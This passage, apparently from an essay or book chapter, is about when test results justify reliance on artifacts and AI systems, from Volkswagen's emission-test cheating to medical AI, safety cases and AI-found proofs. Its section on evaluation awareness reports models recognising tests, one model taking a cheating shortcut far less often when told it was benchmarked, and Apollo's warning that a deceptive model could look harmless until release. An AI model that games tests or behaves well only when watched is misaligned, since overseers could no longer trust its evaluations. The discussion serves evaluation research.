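In each of these cases, the test conditions differed from the conditions of use by accident. A maker can also build an artifact that detects when it is being tested and behaves differently.

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming its diesel cars to detect emissions tests. In an official test, a car follows a fixed pattern of speeds with its driven wheels on rollers. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road, it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

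The cars had an excellent record in the official test, and repeating the test any number of times would not have changed it. A clean car and a dirty car with this software would both pass, so the likelihood ratio was 1. The rule of three would still have given a correct upper bound, but only on the chance of failing when the software had detected a test. Researchers at West Virginia University had chosen the cars expecting them to be clean. In 2014 they exposed the difference between test and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment on board.

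### AI models that suspect a test

AI models can learn to recognise tests without being programmed to, because they learn from enormous amounts of text, some of it about AI testing, and test scenarios often look artificial. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

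The pattern also appears in Chinese models. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months they went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of US models.

The 96 percent figure weakens the inference from the test to ordinary use, but it does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently because it suspected a test, let alone that it would behave badly in use. Its suspicion was correct, and a learner driver who knows she is taking a test may drive just as carefully the next day. But a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would pass, as would one that behaves well everywhere, so passing cannot distinguish them. Passing is still evidence against a third possibility, that the model is careless or harmful even when it thinks someone is checking.

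The rule for distribution shift shows how much a model's suspicion of being tested could weaken a track record. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model misbehaves only when it does not suspect a test, and that it suspects one in 96 percent of tests but never in real use. Unsuspecting episodes would then be 25 times as common in use as in testing. A thousand clean tests would normally put an upper bound of 0.3 percent on the failure rate, but here the bound would rise to 7.5 percent. If the model suspected a test just as often in real use, the bound would stay at 0.3 percent. We can therefore conclude little from the share of tests in which a model is suspicious unless we also know the share in real use and whether suspicion changes what the model does.

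OpenAI has begun to measure the difference in behaviour directly. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the models less safe than they were, the opposite of the Volkswagen case.

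Telling the models only that they were being tested made no significant difference to their results. Telling them what the test measured improved their results substantially, and giving them a false purpose for the test made their results substantially worse. This suggests that a model's guess about what the testers want may matter more than its suspicion that it is being tested.

A smaller experiment found a change in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut that amounted to cheating. The model took the shortcut 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. This was a few days'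 work on one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. The added sentence also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's. But it suggests that testers cannot assume a new version of a model will respond to tests as the last one did.

Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models for deception, warns that a model able both to deceive and to recognise tests could appear harmless until its developers release it. Apollo wants outside testers to have access to models' internal activity, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. With that access, testers can try to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped Texas for California. If the model behaves just as well, the original result becomes more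 credible. If it behaves worse, testers still have to rule out that the intervention damaged something else.

Testers can also do what the West Virginia researchers did and measure behaviour in ordinary use. For an AI model, this means checking a random sample of its real work, or building tests from real tasks so that nothing marks them as artificial. Failures in real work have real consequences, so developers can safely gather evidence from it only where mistakes do little harm or can be reversed.

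## Is reliability enough to justify relying on something no one can explain?

Suppose good tests show that a program reads X-rays correctly 96% of the time. A doctor who uses it doesn't know how it works, and it reports a fracture that she can't see. She has to decide whether its success rate is reason enough to believe it. Philosophers have asked much the same question about eyesight and memory, which people also trust without being able to explain.

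### Reliabilism

In 1979 Alvin Goldman proposed that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The process can sometimes fail, and the believer doesn't have to know how it works. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he reached this view after noticing that guesswork and wishful thinking often lead to false beliefs, while sight, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. By Goldman's standard, Plato's guide could be justified in his opinion about the road to Larissa without any "causal reasoning", as long as he got it from a dependable source.

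Laurence BonJour argued that a reliable process isn't enough to justify a belief. He imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he or anyone else has such a power. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified. Whether or not he is right, a doctor or regulator needs evidence of reliability, which Norman lacks. An untested drug might be excellent, but nobody has a good reason to take it until someone tests it.

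Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raised a different objection. They imagine a woman called Smith who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. She has used her eyes, which is fairly reliable. She has also recognised a maple by its distinctive leaves, which is more reliable, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable, though here the obstruction is transparent. All three descriptions fit the same event. Until reliabilists say which one counts, their theory can't determine whether Smith's belief is justified, and they can't choose a description just because it gives the answer they want. Conee and Feldman thought the prospects for a solution were "worse than bleak".

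Goldman later replied that people can judge reliability without solving this problem. Someone who watches a friend sink over 80 percent of her basketball shots can tell that her technique is reliable even if they can't specify it. James Beebe proposed a rule, roughly, to keep narrowing the description until no further division would change the success rate.

The problem is a practical one for anyone who relies on an artifact. Suppose a hospital has checked 10,000 of the X-ray program's readings:

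| Kind of X-ray | Readings checked | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 96% |
| Children | 800 | 90% |
| Children's wrists | 60 | 80% |
| Children's wrists, portable scanner | 4 | 100% |

If the next patient is a child and the staff X-ray her wrist with the portable scanner, every row describes her. The top row has plenty of data, but most of it comes from adults. The bottom row fits her best but has only four readings, all of them successes, which is compatible with a failure rate of over 50 percent. Beebe's rule doesn't help the hospital much, because four readings are too few to show whether the scanner makes a difference.

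To choose the right success rate, a person needs some understanding of what could affect it. Someone who knows a little about bones would expect the patient's age to matter for a wrist X-ray, but almost certainly not the day of the week. Children's wrists contain growth plates, strips of cartilage that can look like fractures on an X-ray.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied reliabilism to computers in 2018. Their definition, quoted in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025), is that a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computer simulation. Durán extends the idea to machine learning in *Beyond transparency* (2025), where he calls an algorithm reliable if it produces true outputs most of the time. This requires a tendency to get things right over an appropriate range of cases, not just a good track record.

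Nobody can observe a tendency directly, so Durán looks for signs of it, which he calls reliability indicators. Some are technical, such as error rates and results on unfamiliar data. Others are scientific, such as whether the algorithm makes sound use of theories and expert knowledge. A third kind is social, and includes debate and other researchers' attempts to replicate the results. People trust microscopes for similar reasons. The makers use the laws of optics, the users have training, and other scientists can dispute what someone claims to have seen.

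Durán uses a notorious example to show why accuracy is not enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Given one photograph of each kind, the network would rank them correctly about 95 percent of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, so the original result was not just memorization. Durán argues that this result still does not justify believing that a particular stranger is a criminal, because no sound theory connects crime with the shape of a face.

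Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West suggested that the network had learned to detect smiles, since the people without convictions seemed to smile slightly more in their photographs. Better tests, such as ones using photographs all taken the same way, could have exposed this, but the testers would first have had to think about what the network might be using.

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, failed at the technical level, giving six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Durán lists warning signs including inadequate testing, cryptic error messages and no backup if the software failed. An earlier model had some of the same programming errors, but its hardware safety locks kept them from hurting anyone, much as puddling had removed the phosphorus from British iron.

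### Who establishes the reliability?

Users often have less evidence of reliability than they think. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals had a program from the company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked it on 38,455 hospital stays. The program missed 67 percent of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. Hospitals had been relying on it as if it met the computational reliabilist's standard, though a reliabilist can say that it never did.

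Even with good data, it may be unclear whether a doctor or a program is more reliable. Hatherley points out that the answer can depend on whether the comparison covers the whole population, the local community or patients with a particular disease. This is the generality problem again, and he sees no obvious reason to prefer one of these groups to the others.

A program can also change after someone has established its reliability. Developers retrain medical programs because patients and equipment change, and the new version may give a different diagnosis for the same symptoms. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when experts cannot tell why two versions disagree. An update that makes a program more accurate can still lead its users to make more mistakes. Suppose the old version got 100 readings in 1,000 wrong, nearly all of them readings of children's wrists, and doctors had learned to check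 those themselves. If the new version gets only 60 wrong, but they are scattered among readings that doctors have learned to trust, more mistakes will reach patients. Hatherley cites experiments from 2019 in which updates made teams of people and programs less accurate until the users adjusted.

US regulators now let makers of medical software seek approval in advance for planned changes if they explain how they will test each one. This policy handles changes to the program better than changes in what users expect of it.

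Someone also has to vouch for the indicators. Durán accepts that he has not settled which ones matter most or what to do when they conflict. A patient can seldom check any of them. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, suggest that patients and others affected by a decision could use, as one piece of evidence, a record of cases in which a person and an AI system together did better than either alone. They admit that a poor doctor and a poor program could pass this test by doing slightly better together, even if their joint performance was still poor.

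Evidence that something is reliable has to come from outside it. Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes, without checking the tank any other way, that the tank is full and the gauge was right again. After many readings, she decides that the gauge is reliable. An AI developer who relies on a model to grade its own answers risks making the same mistake.

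### London's case for accuracy

Alex London, a philosopher, argued in the *Hastings Center Report* in 2019 that medicine is right to put tested accuracy ahead of explanation. Aspirin was one of his examples. Doctors' theories of disease are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible explanation can be a worse guide than a good test. The heart-rhythm drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths support his case. If regulators insisted on explainable programs and these were less accurate, patients would suffer. London also wanted regulators to restrict each program to the tasks it had been validated for.

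The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the trade-off the same year, arguing that for data with meaningful categories, such as a patient's age and medical history, models simple enough to read are often as accurate as opaque ones. If she is right, the choice London describes arises less often than people think, though it may still arise for images.

Another reply is that medical programs often lack the kind of evidence that drugs have. A drug trial measures what happens to patients, while developers usually test a program on stored records. In the 1990s researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler program, whose rules people could read, had learned from the same records that patients with asthma were less likely to die. They were, because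 hospitals had treated them as urgent and often sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers feared that the neural network had learned the same pattern and would lead hospitals to send asthmatic patients home, so they did not put it into use.

London could answer that nobody had tested the network on the right task. It was good at predicting who would die under existing care, but hospitals wanted to use it to change that care. A trial comparing patients' outcomes would have exposed the danger, but it would have put asthmatic patients at risk, while reading the rule harmed nobody. His argument works well for the few programs that have passed such a trial.

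### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Emily Sullivan, a philosopher of science, argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject, limits what people can understand by using the model more than opacity does. She compares two about equally opaque networks that classify photographs. One identified skin cancers about as well as dermatologists did, and doctors already had a lot of evidence linking the look of a lesion to disease. The other guessed people's sexual orientation from their faces. Its makers thought the results supported a theory about prenatal hormones, but they lacked good evidence for that link, and the network could have been responding to grooming or the choice of photograph.

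Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, reach a similar conclusion about astronomy. The Event Horizon Telescope combines readings from radio telescopes around the world. Many different images would fit these sparse readings, so the software has to make assumptions, such as how smooth the image should be. Neural networks could speed up this work, which is badly behind. A black hole image the collaboration published in 2024 used data from 2018.

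Doboszewski and Elder think that if other methods independently check an opaque network's results, astronomers can trust it and have little need to explain it. They worry more about the simulations of hot gas around Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. These simulations are also opaque, and a network trained on them could reproduce their errors.

Sullivan's claim is about understanding skin cancer or black holes. Someone who wants to know when a network will fail must also consider that the network may not be using the link that scientists have established. Researchers who worked on skin-cancer networks at Stanford later reported that their algorithm was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph included a ruler. Doctors tend to measure the lesions that worry them. Evidence linking a lesion's appearance to cancer would not help anyone find this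 error. To find it, a person would need some idea of what the network was using.

### Intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, says that people take on "intellectual debt" when they use an answer before they can explain it. He thinks this is often worthwhile, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But he worries about people using many unexplained things together. A hundred drugs make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three, far too many to test in separate trials. AI systems increasingly act on one another's output, so they could interact in as many ways.

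His example of an interaction comes from 2011, when two booksellers on Amazon were offering the same book about fly genetics. Each day one seller set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.27059 times the first's. Together they raised the price by about 27 percent a day. At that rate, a $100 book would take about six weeks to reach $1.7 million, the lower of the two prices when a biologist noticed them.

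The example supports only part of Zittrain's argument. As he says, the booksellers' rules were simple. Anyone who knew both could have multiplied the two numbers and predicted the result, but apparently nobody was looking at both. Two things that people understand well can therefore still surprise them in combination. Opacity makes the problem worse, because nobody can do the multiplication without knowing the rules. But people can sometimes foresee how unexplained things will interact, as pharmacologists could with terfenadine once they knew about one liver enzyme. Limits can also help when prediction fails, as a maximum price would have done for the booksellers.

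Zittrain proposes keeping a collective record of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers know which explanations to look for first. This seems sensible, because a missing or false explanation causes harm sooner in some cases than in others. The false explanation of why lemon juice prevented scurvy did little harm until the British navy switched to limes.

### What can stand in for an explanation

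Drug regulators combine trials with monitoring after release, which can reveal harms too rare for a trial to detect. Doctors may well notice a few deaths if the deaths are unusual, as they were with terfenadine. They are less likely to notice extra heart attacks, because heart attacks are common. Detecting the extra heart attacks with rofecoxib took a comparison with a placebo. Monitoring an AI program has the same weakness. Hospital staff will probably spot an absurd diagnosis long before they spot a small rise in missed cancers.

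Regulators can also restrict a tool to the conditions in which it was tested. In 2018 the FDA approved IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the images. In a trial of 900 patients at ordinary clinics, it had caught about 87 percent of cases. The approval covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, which kept patients similar to those in the trial. Patients with a positive result were to see an eye specialist, who could correct false alarms. These safeguards did less for patients whose disease the program missed.

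A safety case is a written argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring safety cases from offshore oil operators after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people. A safety case doesn't have to explain everything about the system. For an opaque AI model, the argument might be that the model can't do serious harm, or that safeguards would stop it from doing so. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described both kinds of argument in 2024.

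Writing the argument down helps only if other people check it for weak steps. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which Charles Haddon-Cave, in his official review, called "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

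### Proofs that nobody has to read

A formal proof can cover every possible case, which tests rarely can. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Someone who trusts the checker and understands exactly what it has checked can rely on the result without following the argument.

Computer scientists had to decide whether to rely on such a result in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, said that no algorithm could do better than 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. An OpenAI system refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is roughly

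2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

where C is a constant. As n grows, this exponent eventually falls below cn, however small c is. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a similar refutation. An internal Claude model had found its core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Hexagon, the website that hosts the paper, labels it "Human understanding: some parts".

Lean had checked a version of OpenAI's proof with a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the written version gives. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 28 October 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself but thought it safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted simpler proofs. Cook reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass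 followed a month later with a self-contained 18-page proof. Mazor and Pass said that the main ideas behind its constructions were their own, but that they had used ChatGPT extensively to explore approaches.

Doctors used aspirin for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked, whereas complexity theorists had simpler proofs within days. People can inspect every step of a formal proof, which they can't do with a drug. Other results may take longer to understand. Aaronson (2026), another complexity theorist, wrote when the refutation appeared that people in the field were still struggling to understand earlier results from AI.

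Many questions also remain open now that the hypothesis is known to be false. Researchers had shown that various other problems must be hard if the hypothesis is true. Those problems may still be hard, but proving it now requires separate arguments. Fortnow explains that the new algorithm doesn't help with the travelling salesman problem, for instance, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The result also doesn't imply that fast software will follow. The saving depends on the fraction log log n/√(log n), which only about halves between a million variables and 10¹⁰⁰.

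Proof can also support reliance on software that people use every day. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. Engineers usually look for crashes in such code by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Trying every ten-byte input would take 38 million years at a billion tests a second. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes.

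According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, the proofs run to about 180 million lines, so people have to rely on the checker. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

The guarantees do not show that these libraries are safe in general. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 particular test programs, running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Most personal computers and phones use other kinds of processor. A real chip can also do things that a model leaves out, as Thompson's did when it distinguished two tones. Even a program that never crashes can give the wrong answer.

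To prove that a program gives the right answer, someone has to state exactly what the right answer is. That is possible for a program that sorts a list, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what a fracture looks like on an X-ray. Engineers can prove narrower facts about a neural network, for example that slightly changing the brightness of one image will not change its diagnosis. A doctor would then know that a reported fracture didn't depend on the image's exact brightness, but she would still need evidence from other patients to judge whether the report was right.
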